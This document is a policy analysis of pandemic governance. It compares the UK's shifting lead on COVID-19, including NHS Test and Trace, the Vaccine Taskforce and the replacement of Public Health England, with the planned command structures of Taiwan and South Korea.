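Hancock denied misleading anyone and said that nobody had raised these concerns with him at the time. But Wormald said they had discussed the matter once, and that Hancock could not have doubted that some people thought he was overpromising. Wormald had believed, though, that the critics were a handful of people who disliked Hancock. Johnson recognised a "chronic optimism bias" at DHSC but thought that Hancock was doing a good job in difficult circumstances and that replacing him would be too disruptive.

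Most of Hancock's critics worked at No 10 or the Cabinet Office, which had their own failures to explain, so they had a motive to blame DHSC. Wormald's evidence is harder to dismiss because he worked for Hancock and admitted to a conversation that reflects badly on both of them.

The centre had also left itself poorly placed to question DHSC's reassurances. Under the model, DHSC was responsible for both running the response and reporting on its progress, and in March the government put Hancock in charge of the group meant to check the department's work. The Cabinet Office had little data with which to challenge him. Ministers' briefings from 24 January contained few figures and little analysis, and officials did not have an interactive dashboard until 24 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) adds that many people already believed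 the UK was well prepared, which made good news from DHSC more credible than it should have been.

### Inside No 10

The review by MacNamara and Reynolds in May 2020 found "hostile ways of working" within and between No 10 and the Cabinet Office. Men dominated meetings, and colleagues ignored junior women or talked over them. MacNamara believed this affected policy as well as morale. For example, little thought went into what a lockdown would mean for victims of domestic abuse. Johnson conceded that too many meetings had been "too male dominated" but denied that ministers had overlooked the effects on women.

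Hallett calls the culture toxic and chaotic and holds Dominic Cummings, Johnson's adviser, responsible for much of it. Cummings also confused people about who was in charge. Hancock said Cummings had told a morning meeting that decisions did not need to go to the prime minister. When Cummings asked MacNamara to do something, she could not tell whether Johnson wanted it done. The case for a central lead depends on everybody believing that officials at No 10 speak for the prime minister.

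Hallett credits Cummings with bringing about the change of strategy in mid-March. Johnson said he preferred a "disputatious culture" to one that quietly accepted whatever he or the scientists said, and denied that the atmosphere had made any difference to decisions. Hallett accepts the need for challenge but not Johnson's claim that the culture did no harm. The chaos made advice worse, and No 10 and the Cabinet Office struggled to recruit senior people. It also helped push out Sedwill, who learned in May that Johnson had lost confidence in him.

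Many witnesses complained that Johnson kept changing his mind. On 26 August Simon Case, then the senior official at No 10, wrote in a private message that Johnson "changes strategic direction every day". On the morning of 18 September Case, by now cabinet secretary, told Hancock that Johnson was warming to a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. By the end of the day Johnson wanted to keep local restrictions and enforce them more strictly. He announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October, six weeks after advisers first recommended new restrictions.

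### The cost of delay

On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and a week later it began the first lockdown by ordering them to stay at home. According to modelling cited by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July if the government had given that order on 16 March or immediately afterwards.

This estimate depends on how people would have responded to an earlier order. Some had already changed their behaviour, and the more they had done so, the less difference an order would have made. The estimate also covers only the first wave, so it does not measure how many of those people would have survived the second. But whatever the exact number, each day of delay during exponential growth adds more cases than the day before.

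The inquiry also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. It is less confident about this, and the evidence is necessarily weaker, because modellers can more easily simulate a known policy starting on a different date than predict what ministers would have done once a milder one had started to work.

DHSC's role as lead department cannot have directly caused the delay between 16 and 23 March, because Johnson had already been chairing COBR for some time. DHSC's earlier assurances may have contributed, since they made the threat look more manageable than it was. Those assurances do not explain the six-week delay in autumn, when Johnson had the taskforce, both committees and the experience of the spring.

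### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Health is a devolved responsibility, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each had their own health minister, chief medical officer and emergency plans. Scotland activated its Resilience Room, a forum for ministers and officials, on 29 January 2020. Wales convened its Civil Contingencies Group on 4 February. Northern Ireland had a system that was supposed to feed directly into COBR, but ministers did not decide to activate it until 16 March, and its hub opened ten days later. Only 2 of 85 trained civil servants had volunteered to staff the hub, and the head of the civil service had no power to order the others to work there.

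The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at first depended too heavily on the UK government to lead the response, and that all four governments had underestimated the threat.

Northern Ireland came closest to keeping the lead department model. Its government is a compulsory coalition, made up of five parties in 2020. Neither the first minister nor the deputy first minister can direct another minister's department. The local Department of Health took control early because it had the expertise and access to the UK's scientific advisers. First Minister Arlene Foster and Deputy First Minister Michelle O'Neill admitted that the coalition as a whole had no real oversight of the response until about mid-March. They sometimes learned from the news what the health department was doing. On 26 March ministers were still asking where the "centre" of decision-making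 was.

Party divisions later affected decisions too. In November, ministers from the Democratic Unionist Party twice blocked an extension of restrictions with a cross-community vote, a safeguard from the 1998 peace agreement. Hallett considers this use of the safeguard inappropriate because both communities included people whom the restrictions would protect and people whose income they would reduce.

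In **Scotland**, decision-making centred on the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon. On 17 March her Cabinet agreed to think further about closing schools. Sturgeon and her deputy, John Swinney, then settled the matter between themselves, and she told the public the next day that schools would probably close. From August she held "Gold" meetings with senior advisers, usually the day before the Cabinet met. Nobody kept formal minutes, because she did not consider them decision-making meetings. Hallett praises Sturgeon's diligence but concludes that the Cabinet often just ratified what a few people had decided.

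Hallett's account is most favourable to **Wales**. Ministers there continued to make decisions in Cabinet, usually by consensus, and the inquiry found only two occasions on which the first minister, Mark Drakeford, had to settle a disagreement. Wales had a small government whose leading members already knew one another, so its method may not work for a much larger UK Cabinet. Despite its good process, Wales was slow to see the danger. It was one of the four governments that did "too little, too late", and its officials did not assess how the lockdown would affect different groups until two months after it had started.

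By May 2020 the devolved governments depended less on London. They had their own data dashboards, and Scotland and Wales had published separate frameworks for easing the lockdown. From 7 May the Welsh Cabinet used its framework to review restrictions every 21 days, and on 15 May it published a "traffic light" guide to lifting them. The rules soon differed between nations. In September Scotland left children under 12 out of its limit of six people at a gathering, but England counted them because officials wanted a simple rule. In October Wales went into a short "firebreak" lockdown while Johnson was still resisting one for England. Moving the lead to No 10 therefore gave Johnson more control over policy in England than in the UK as a whole.

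### What moving the lead changed

Moving the response to No 10 solved the problem of authority within the UK government, because Johnson could settle disputes between DHSC and the Treasury and Hancock could not. Northern Ireland shows what might have happened if nobody could settle them. After May 2020, the taskforce also gave Johnson a fuller picture of his options.

But Johnson still had to make up his mind. Sedwill said he had used formal meetings to "force a decision" and hold the government to it, but admitted that this had not changed how Johnson behaved with his inner circle. The prime minister can step in when a lead department hesitates, but only the Cabinet is well placed to press a hesitant prime minister for a decision, and Johnson had mostly kept it out of the discussion until late. Hallett thinks that a proper Cabinet debate might have made his choices easier and led to earlier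 action. That is plausible for the autumn, when there was time to consult, but less convincing for March, and she acknowledges that consulting so large a Cabinet could slow the first response to an emergency.

She proposes planning the move in advance. COBR would handle the opening phase, then a strategy group and an operations group would take over, supported by a taskforce, and the Cabinet would have a defined role. The UK government has since set out principles for such a taskforce. Deciding when to switch will be the difficult part, because the plans contained no test for when a short emergency had become a long one.

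The UK had no equivalent of FEMA to take operational work away from the health department. If Gove was right that the government had asked too much of DHSC, putting the prime minister in charge of COBR could not solve that problem. No 10 could demand more tests and protective equipment, but it still needed someone to buy and deliver them.

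## The bodies the UK created during the pandemic

British ministers relied on bodies outside the pandemic plans for much of their buying and delivery. In April 2020 they set up the Vaccine Taskforce to buy vaccines, and in May they launched NHS Test and Trace to run testing and contact tracing in England. In August they announced that they would abolish Public Health England (PHE), the expert agency that had traced the contacts of the first cases. The taskforce's reputation as a triumph and Test and Trace's as an expensive failure are both partly deserved. The usual explanation for the difference, that the taskforce had a simpler chain of command, doesn't fit the facts very well.

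### NHS Test and Trace

PHE was responsible for responding to public health emergencies, and local authorities' directors of public health had a legal duty to control outbreaks. They knew how to trace contacts but had far too few people and tests for a pandemic. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers heard that PHE could cope with about five new cases a week, or perhaps 50 if it expanded. The government stopped comprehensive contact tracing in mid-March.

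The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* came out on 19 November 2026. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*, Hallett blames the decision to stop on a shortage of tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. Scientists had developed an effective test by mid-January, but the UK could not use it on a large scale.

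NHS Test and Trace began work on 28 May. Despite its name, it was part of DHSC, which controlled its finances, information and staffing. Its executive chair, Dido Harding, was a Conservative peer who had run the telecoms company TalkTalk. She reported to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, bypassing DHSC's ministers and permanent secretary. *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, warns that these dual reporting lines risked making accountability unclear. The auditors had seen no evidence that the arrangement caused harm, but they had not looked for it systematically.

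DHSC was already building a centralised system for testing, and the new service extended that model to tracing. Officials did not set out their reasons for this in a business case until September. DHSC had considered using civil servants and government call centres to make the calls but judged this unfeasible. The National Audit Office found no evidence that DHSC had asked whether councils could supply the staff. Test and Trace replied that, in the time available, it could only start by building central capacity. The September business case rejected a fully local service with no national capacity, but did not examine other ways of giving councils a larger role.

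Contractors therefore did much of the work. The tracing budget of £1.3 billion included up to £720 million for call handlers from two outsourcing companies, Serco and Sitel. The official who led central tracing between June and November said in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Michael Brodie, the head of the NHS Business Services Authority, had set up the call centres with a small team. An internal government review of 15 other countries found that some had hired private companies to expand testing, but none had done so for tracing, where they had generally built on their existing public health staff.

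PHE's regional teams kept the more complicated cases, such as possible outbreaks in workplaces. From July, councils set up their own schemes to find people the national service could not reach. In August, Test and Trace cut the number of national tracers and assigned some of its specialists to help the local schemes. By spring 2021, nearly every council had a tracing scheme, and some areas were trying out local control of all tracing.

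### What Test and Trace spent and achieved

The £37 billion often given as the cost of Test and Trace is a budget figure, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025). In its first financial year the service spent £13.5 billion of the £22.2 billion available, according to unaudited figures in the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). About £10.4 billion went on testing, £1.8 billion on controlling local outbreaks and only £0.9 billion on tracing. Much of the underspend came from mass testing, which started late and attracted fewer people than expected.

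The service signed 964 contracts that year, worth £14.1 billion. It awarded 70 per cent of its early contracts, by value, without competition under emergency rules. It also depended on management consultants. It planned to reduce their numbers, but it had 2,239 in April 2021, slightly more than in December 2020. They made up 45 per cent of its central staff.

Its performance improved considerably over the year:

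| Measure | Benchmark | To early November 2020 | To spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results within 24 hours for community tests taken in person | 24-hour target | 41% on average | 90% in the last week of April |
| Identified contacts reached | At least 80% | 66% | 84–94% each week from December |
| Laboratory capacity used | 85% recommended in 2020, 80% safe limit in 2021 | 68% on average | 45% on average |
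| Paid time that tracing and call centre staff spent working | 50% target in 2021 | 1–56%, depending on the day | 11–49%, depending on the day |

Test and Trace performed worse than these averages in two periods. In September 2020, schools and universities reopened and demand for tests rose much faster than the service had expected. Laboratories built up backlogs, and the service rationed tests and told some people to travel hundreds of miles for one. By mid-October, only 14 per cent of people tested in person in the community were getting their results within a day. The figure recovered to 38 per cent by early November but fell to 17 per cent at one point in December, when infections surged. For much of the rest of the time, the government paid for capacity it did not use.

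The share of contacts reached also overstates the service's coverage, because it includes only contacts the service knew about. Between May and early November 2020, the service reached 630,000 of the 850,000 people who tested positive, or 74 per cent. If the people it missed had as many contacts as those it reached, then 66 per cent of identified contacts was about 49 per cent of all the contacts of people who tested positive (0.74 × 0.66). By mid-March 2021, it was reaching 90 per cent of people who tested positive and at least 85 per cent of their identified contacts, for a combined figure of about 77 per cent.

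Even this leaves out infected people who never took a test. Surveys suggested that only a minority of people with symptoms asked for one. If, for example, four in ten infected people had taken a test, then even in its best period the service would have reached only about three in ten of all contacts. The service was also often late. Scientific advisers wanted contacts to be isolating within 48 hours of the service identifying a case. From January to April 2021, the median time from the start of a person's symptoms to the service reaching one of their contacts was 74 to 97 hours, though this includes the time before the person booked a test.

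The service's own modelling suggested that testing, tracing and isolation together reduced the R number, the average number of people each case infects, by 18 to 33 per cent in October 2020. Most of the reduction came from people staying at home as soon as they developed symptoms, which many would presumably have done without the £22 billion service. The modelling also used a baseline in which nobody isolated, so it probably overstates the effect. A DHSC-funded study of the contact-tracing app estimated that it prevented between 100,000 and 900,000 cases in three months, a range too wide to be much help in judging value for money.

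One witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the business case for Test and Trace had justified the cost partly by the aim of avoiding a second national lockdown. England had two more national lockdowns after the first, although a service could have prevented many infections without meeting such a demanding goal. In October 2021 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, concluded that Test and Trace had failed in its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and helping people return to a more normal life.

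Hallett is kinder about the later system, which she calls "extremely effective" once established. She says that a lack of planning and a failure to work with existing laboratories and local tracing experts held back the early efforts. The figures support her on the speed of improvement, but give less support to "extremely effective", unless effectiveness means the number of tests and calls the system could handle. Reaching large numbers of people also kept many from working. During the "pingdemic", when the app sent huge numbers of people alerts to isolate, about 4.5 million people were isolating in a single week.

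### The Vaccine Taskforce

The pandemic plans had concentrated on influenza, for which manufacturers already knew how to make vaccines. No organisation was responsible for finding and buying a vaccine against a new coronavirus. PHE bought vaccines for routine immunisation for DHSC. By April 2020 DHSC was struggling to find enough protective equipment, and Dominic Cummings, one of Hancock's fiercest critics, later told MPs that this was why he and Sir Patrick Vallance had wanted to take responsibility for vaccines away from the department.

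The government put the taskforce in the business department. In May, Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new drugs, to chair it. She reported to him and left at the end of the year. Her team combined civil servants with people from the pharmaceutical industry. A small panel of ministers, including one from the Treasury, approved its deals, so it did not have to take each one through several departments.

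The taskforce's main investment rule was to buy several kinds of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. If each candidate had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, buying seven instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least one working vaccine from 30 per cent to about 92 per cent (1 − 0.7⁷). Vaccines that use the same technology may fail for the same reason, so seven similar ones would give much less protection against failure. The taskforce chose seven vaccines of four different types.

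By December 2020, the Vaccine Taskforce had contracts for five vaccines, covering up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and outline agreements with two more companies for another 90 million doses. Together, these amounted to more than five doses for everyone in the UK. Auditors put the total cost of the vaccine programme, including manufacturing and giving the injections in England, at up to £11.7 billion. Buying several vaccines insured against some of them failing, but it meant that if several worked, the UK would have paid for doses it did not need.

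The UK approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that the four nations gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, and that about 87 per cent of people over 12 had received two doses by June 2022. Hello Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"* notes that Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026) cites a study which estimated that the pace of vaccination had saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland.

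The taskforce was responsible for only part of this. The NHS gave most of the injections, and Oxford scientists had begun work on their vaccine before the taskforce existed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry’s *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* praises the taskforce's "excellent work" and the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk, but also credits the country's clinical research infrastructure, an existing network of vaccine experts and the medicines regulator. The taskforce's most distinctive contribution was getting contracts signed early.

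The Vaccine Taskforce was less successful in its aim of building lasting capacity to make vaccines in the UK, which was harder to achieve and to check than early deliveries. In September 2021 the government cancelled its contract with Valneva, which was going to make vaccines in Scotland. In 2022 it approved the sale of a new vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire to a private company.

### The end of Public Health England

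In 2020 PHE was an executive agency of DHSC, so it had its own chief executive but answered to the health secretary. It ran specialist laboratories and responded to outbreaks, and it also advised on obesity, smoking and other causes of ill health. When the government needed hundreds of thousands of tests a day, ministers and newspapers criticised PHE for expanding testing too slowly. Duncan Selbie, its chief executive, replied that mass diagnostic testing had never been PHE's job.

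Selbie had a good case. An agency with a few specialist laboratories can develop a test and check that it works, but it cannot process 500,000 samples a day unless somebody gives it the money and tells it to prepare. PHE reported to DHSC, which was responsible for pandemic planning. A fairer criticism of PHE is that it did not make more use of other laboratories early on, though DHSC could have arranged that too. Hallett criticised the government for not knowing what testing capacity the country already had, and that criticism applies to the whole system.

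On 18 August 2020 Hancock announced that a National Institute for Health Protection would replace PHE. The institute would combine PHE's work on infectious disease with Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new unit that analysed data on the virus. Two people who had built Test and Trace would oversee PHE's closure. Harding would be interim head of the institute, and Brodie, who had set up the tracing call centres, became interim chief executive of PHE.

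Hancock wanted one body to concentrate on pandemics and other external threats to health. He argued that PHE's scientists and Test and Trace's large operation belonged together, and that the country needed permanent capacity in case a new influenza appeared while COVID-19 was still spreading. This argument was reasonable, because PHE, Test and Trace and local authorities were all tracing contacts at the time, and much of the difficulty was in connecting their work.

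Critics objected mainly to the timing, because PHE's staff learned just before the autumn wave that their agency would close, and no inquiry had yet examined what had gone wrong. Richard Murray, the chief executive of the King's Fund, a health think tank, said that PHE seemed to have been found guilty without a trial. Others worried about separating infectious disease work from health improvement, since obesity and smoking affect how severe an infection is.

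The change took over a year to complete. The government renamed the new body the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in March 2021 and formally established it in April, under Jenny Harries, but it was not fully operational until October. PHE's work on obesity, smoking and health inequalities went to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, inside DHSC, and some other functions went to the NHS. UKHSA also answered to DHSC, so it did not keep the separate reporting line that Harding had.

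The National Audit Office warned in June 2021 that the transition might distract Test and Trace from containing the virus, because staff had to plan the restructuring on top of their usual work. Test and Trace said uncertainty about the change was one reason it still depended on consultants, and local officials said they did not know what their future role would be. Nobody has measured whether these problems led to more infections. The autumn testing crisis is poor evidence that they did, since its immediate cause was a failure to predict demand.

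In January 2023, the government's chief auditor could not give an opinion on UKHSA's first annual accounts because the agency had not provided enough evidence to support them. The agency had taken over Test and Trace's very large contracts and stocks, which would have been hard for any new organisation to account for.

### Why the results differed

| | NHS Test and Trace | Vaccine Taskforce | UKHSA |
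|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the work before | PHE and local authorities | Nobody for a new coronavirus vaccine; PHE bought routine vaccines | PHE and Test and Trace |
| Started | May 2020 | April 2020 | April 2021, fully in October |
| Located in | DHSC | The business department | DHSC |
| Head reported to | The prime minister and cabinet secretary | The prime minister | DHSC |
| Main work | Running a nationwide service | Choosing and buying vaccines | Protecting against health threats, including testing and tracing |
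| Money | £13.5 billion spent in 2020–21 | £2.9 billion in contracts by December 2020 | Took over Test and Trace's contracts and stocks |

Harding and Bingham both came from business, ran teams inside a department and reported to Johnson, so a direct line to the prime minister cannot explain why one did better. They differed more in how many other people they depended on. Bingham had to persuade companies to sell and ministers to pay. Harding had to connect test sites, laboratories, call centres, PHE and councils, and then needed millions of people to book tests, name their contacts and stay at home. In one survey, only 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully followed the isolation rules.

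The breadth of the goal also mattered. Officials can easily define a contract for 40 million doses and check whether the doses have arrived. Achieving a goal such as "enable people to return to a more normal way of life" also depends on lockdowns, new variants and vaccines. The taskforce had mixed results on its broader aim of strengthening British manufacturing, which suggests that the task, as well as the team, contributed to its success.

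Test and Trace was a huge buyer as well as a service, and the government's purchases of protective equipment went badly, so the UK's experience doesn't show that temporary bodies are good at buying things and bad at running services. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), which introduces its report on procurement, blames a poorly prepared system for wasting billions of pounds. The taskforce had specialists who understood its market and enough time to negotiate before the products existed, while buyers of masks in March 2020 were competing for goods that hospitals needed the same week.

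Luck also makes it harder to compare the Vaccine Taskforce with Test and Trace. If the leading vaccines had failed their trials, the taskforce would have bought nothing useful with the same contracts, and it might now have Test and Trace's reputation. There is also no way to know how DHSC would have done with Bingham's money and advisers, or how PHE and the councils would have done with Harding's. UKHSA's record can't settle the question either, because the agency became fully operational after the first vaccination campaign and the worst waves of deaths.

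The evidence on how to use existing local staff is better, because ministers first gave them a minor role in the national service and then expanded it within months. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, a statement for the Association of Directors of Public Health, De Souza (2026) welcomes plans for a single UK-wide system but asks for local responsibilities to be defined from the outset, and for data detailed enough to show local teams which postcodes have cases.

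## Taiwan and South Korea, where the planned structure was used

Taiwan and South Korea already had rules for raising the level of command as an outbreak grew. They wrote these rules after other coronavirus epidemics, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015. In early 2020 both mostly followed them, while the US and UK governments changed who led the response in ways their plans did not provide for.

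### Taiwan's command centre

SARS killed 181 people in Taiwan, out of 668 probable cases, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. The government then gave itself the power to open a Central Epidemic Command Center, under Article 17 of the *Communicable Disease Control Act*. The Ministry of Health and Welfare administers the act. If it thinks an outbreak at home or abroad is serious enough, it can open the centre with the cabinet's approval and appoint one commander to "unify command, supervise and coordinate" government bodies at every level, state companies and civic groups, with military support if necessary.

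In the US, HHS had found no statute that let it direct other departments. Taiwan's act goes much further:

- Each ministry has its tasks in advance. The economics ministry looks after the supply of protective equipment, for example, and the interior ministry controls who enters and leaves.
- Local governments can restrict schools, gatherings and traffic, but while the centre is open they must do so as its commander instructs.
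- On the commander's instructions, government bodies can take over hospitals, call up staff and requisition private goods, buildings and land. They have to pay compensation.

The Central Epidemic Command Center opened on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. It started at level 3, the lowest, under Chou Chih-haw, the head of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC). At a meeting that afternoon, the vice premier told all government agencies to support the health ministry fully (Ministry of Health and Welfare, *Taiwan CDC announces activation of Central Epidemic Command Center*, 2020).

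On 23 January, the day Wuhan shut down its public transport, the centre rose to level 2 and the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, replaced Chou as commander. The new measures covered immigration and aviation, which a health minister does not normally oversee. According to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *In response to Wuhan pneumonia outbreak, Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC) raises* (2020), immigration officers now had to turn away people who lived in Wuhan, and airlines had to check passengers' place of residence before boarding.

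Premier Su Tseng-chang raised the centre to level 1 on 27 February at the suggestion of Chen, who had seen other countries pass 1,000 cases in less than five days. Su could then have taken command himself, and reporters asked why he hadn't. According to Taipei Times (2020), his spokeswoman replied that Taiwan had so far had only minor community outbreaks, which showed that Chen was the right person for the job. The main change was that deputy ministers from the relevant agencies had to be on standby at the centre at all times. A department could no longer send someone too junior to make commitments on its behalf, a problem one White House adviser had complained about in the early American meetings.

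At level 1, the centre had ten groups in three sections for intelligence, operations and logistics, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Central Epidemic Command Center* (2020). This structure looks much like incident command with an expert panel added. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* reports that the centre also held a press conference every day. The same body therefore issued instructions and explained them to the public.

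(The centre's levels count down as an outbreak gets worse. The public alert levels it announced in May 2021, which Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's four COVID-19 alert levels and how they affect you* sets out, count up. A level 1 centre was therefore running a country on a level 2 alert.)

The centre closed on 1 May 2023, its 1,197th day by its own count. Victor Wang, a deputy health minister, was running it by then. The centre had proposed closing because most of its work had become routine, and the premier agreed, according to Taipei Times (2023). The health ministry took the work back and set up a task force and an expert panel to continue it. Some emergency authorisations also lapsed, including those for 51 types of test.

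### How a command passed through the centre

Taiwan imported about 90 per cent of its masks before the pandemic, and its own factories made only 1.88 million a day for a population of 23.6 million. *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020) reports that the government had 44 million surgical masks in stock before the first case, or fewer than two per person.

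People began panic-buying masks as soon as Taiwan confirmed its first case. The Taiwan CDC released two million from its stockpile to shops in the last ten days of January, but demand was far greater. The centre banned exports of medical masks on 23 January and requisitioned all domestic production on 31 January. It expected about 4 million masks a day and set aside 2.6 million of them for the public, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Requisitioned and distributed of all domestically produced medical and surgical-grade face masks* (2020).

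Under the first sales plan, shops could sell each customer three masks a day, so fewer than 900,000 customers, under 4 per cent of the population, were enough to buy up the day's supply. People who had missed out complained online, and *Evolving public behavior and attitudes towards COVID-19 and face masks in Taiwan* attributes the next policy change to those complaints. From 6 February, adults could buy two masks a week, at NT$5 (about 17 US cents) each, by showing their national health insurance card.

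Several bodies had to act for this to work:

- The National Health Insurance Administration built the sales system on a network that pharmacies already used for insurance. It also published each pharmacy's stock, so that software developers could make apps showing where masks were available.
- The centre adjusted distribution every week to match demand, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Good resource allocation*.
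- The economics ministry arranged 60 new production lines, and the premier approved 30 more. Output reached 13 million masks a day by the end of March and 18 million by May, according to *The Outcome and Implications of Public Precautionary Measures in Taiwan*.

The act provided the legal authority for much of this before the shortage began. It allowed the requisitioning, exempted sales of the requisitioned goods from business tax, and suspended some competition and labelling rules.

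*Strategies for supplying face masks to the population of Taiwan* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weekly supply rose from 0.5 masks per person at the start of rationing to 5.1 in mid-April. Purchases roughly matched each age group's share of the population. Some of the researchers worked for the Taiwan CDC, but their figures come from sales records and are probably sound. The study can't show whether the masks prevented infections, because it counts only 55 locally acquired cases up to early August 2020.

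The scheme also attracted fraud. One manufacturer supplied the rationing system with industrial-grade masks from China. Another imported 7.2 million such masks and sold them as medical masks made in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The economics ministry then required importers to get its approval.

### What MERS changed in South Korea

South Korea also had a plan before MERS. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) had a division for public health crises from 2007, and a national disaster plan described what to do in each phase of an outbreak. In May 2015 a traveller returned from the Middle East with the virus, and it spread through hospitals. There were 186 cases and 38 deaths, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, and 44 per cent of those infected were patients who caught the virus at one of 17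 hospitals.

The health authorities did not at first tell the public which hospitals had cases. *COVID-19 Pandemic, Transparency, and “Polidemic” in the Republic of Korea* names this slow and incomplete disclosure as one of the major causes of the social unrest and economic losses that followed. *Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease*, a statistical study of daily case counts, found that new cases fell significantly after the government published the list of hospitals. Quarantine and infection control were also improving in those weeks, so the list probably explains only part of the drop.

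A National Assembly committee held nine hearings, and the Assembly asked the state auditors to investigate. The reforms that followed gave KCDC wider authority to coordinate ministries in a health emergency and made its director the chair of the national infectious disease committee. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* reports that full-time epidemiologists also began staffing an emergency operations centre around the clock.

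The legislature also required the government to publish where infected people had been, which transport they had used and which clinics they had visited. The health ministry and KCDC could collect personal data for this purpose without consent or a court's approval, according to *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods*. In December 2019, just before the news from Wuhan, KCDC ran a tabletop exercise on an unforeseen disease outbreak.

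### A divided lead, by design

South Korea has four alert levels (blue, yellow, orange and red), and the higher levels bring in more senior leaders. The government moved from yellow to orange on 27 January 2020. The health minister then opened a headquarters in his ministry to support KCDC, which was running its own disease control headquarters.

The South Korean government raised its alert level to red on 23 February, after an outbreak in the city of Daegu. *An Overview of COVID-19 in Korea* explains that the red alert brought in a third body, the Central Disaster and Safety Countermeasures Headquarters, to unite the whole government under the prime minister. The health minister, Park Neung-hoo, became the first deputy head of this body. According to Asia Business Daily, he said the headquarters would build on the existing system, with KCDC still at the centre of disease control.

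The interior ministry normally directs this headquarters, but Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun led it in person, which Park said no prime minister had done before. *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19* reports that Chung chaired its meetings almost every day until late April, with officials from the ministries and all 17 provinces and major cities.

The lead in South Korea was therefore as divided as it was in Washington after 19 March, but the alert scale had provided for the division. It added a political layer above the disease agency without taking the agency's job away. Taiwan kept the roles closer together:

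| | Taiwan from 27 February 2020 | South Korea from 23 February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding policy | The health minister as commander, with the premier's backing | The prime minister's headquarters, advised by KCDC on the disease |
| Coordinating departments | The command centre, with deputy ministers on standby | The prime minister's headquarters |
| Running operations | Ministries and local governments, on the commander's instructions | KCDC for disease control, with the health ministry and local governments |
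| Speaking to the public | The command centre's daily briefing | KCDC and the health ministry |

On 12 September 2020, South Korea changed KCDC again, taking it out of the health ministry and making it an independent body, the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA). According to Pink Sheet's *Korea CDC Promoted To Independent Infectious Disease 'Control Tower' Amid COVID-19*, the agency could now set infectious disease policy and carry out its own research. The government also created five regional centres, a new research institute and a vice minister for health, and legislators raised the number of epidemic investigators set in law from 30 to 100, according to Shin and Ki (2026), in *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*. Less than a month before KDCA was created, the British government had also announced a reorganisation, but it chose to break up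 its existing agency, Public Health England, rather than promote it.

### The results, early and late

By 6 June 2020, Taiwan had recorded 440 cases, most of them from abroad, and 7 deaths (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*, 2020). South Korea, with just over twice the population, had about 11,700 cases and 270 deaths, and the UK had over 40,000 deaths. That is about 0.3 deaths per million people in Taiwan, 5 in South Korea and 600 in the UK.

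On 10 May 2021, Chen announced that the virus was spreading in the community in Taiwan. The country had fixed the previous year's mask shortage, and Taipei Times (2021) reported that it had more than 800 million in stock. But it had received little more than 300,000 doses of vaccine. The death toll rose from 12 at the start of May to about 850 by the end of the year. Restrictions brought local cases back to almost zero by late August, while Japan and the United States donated vaccine.

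The Omicron variant ended both countries' attempts to keep infections low. In mid-March 2022, South Korea reported more than 600,000 cases in one day. It had recorded about 5,600 deaths by the end of 2021. Shin and Ki count 34.6 million cases and more than 30,000 deaths for 2020 to 2023, so over four-fifths of the deaths came after 2021. Taiwan's death toll rose from about 850 to about 15,000 during 2022.

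These later deaths make the early record less impressive, but Taiwan's death rate was still far lower than that of the United States. By the end of 2022, Taiwan had lost about 640 people per million and the United States about 3,300. Countries count COVID-19 deaths differently, but hardly by enough to explain a fivefold gap. The delay also left time for vaccination. South Korea had given 70 per cent of its people a first dose by September 2021, before most of its infections occurred.

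### Criticism at home

Some Taiwanese lawyers thought the command centre had too much power. Weng Hsiao-ling, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, said at a discussion in August 2021 that measures infringing on people's rights needed legislation, according to Taipei Times (2021). She said other countries had passed laws to make people wear masks, while the centre had used an administrative order. Another critic, Chien, objected that one article of the law was more powerful than a presidential emergency order.

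Their objection was reasonable, because the act is specific about requisitioning and quarantine but also lets the authorities take "other disease control measures", which could cover almost anything. Article 17 also sets no time limit on the centre. Several US states had by then limited governors to 21 or 30 days of emergency power without a vote, while Taiwan's centre stayed open for more than three years.

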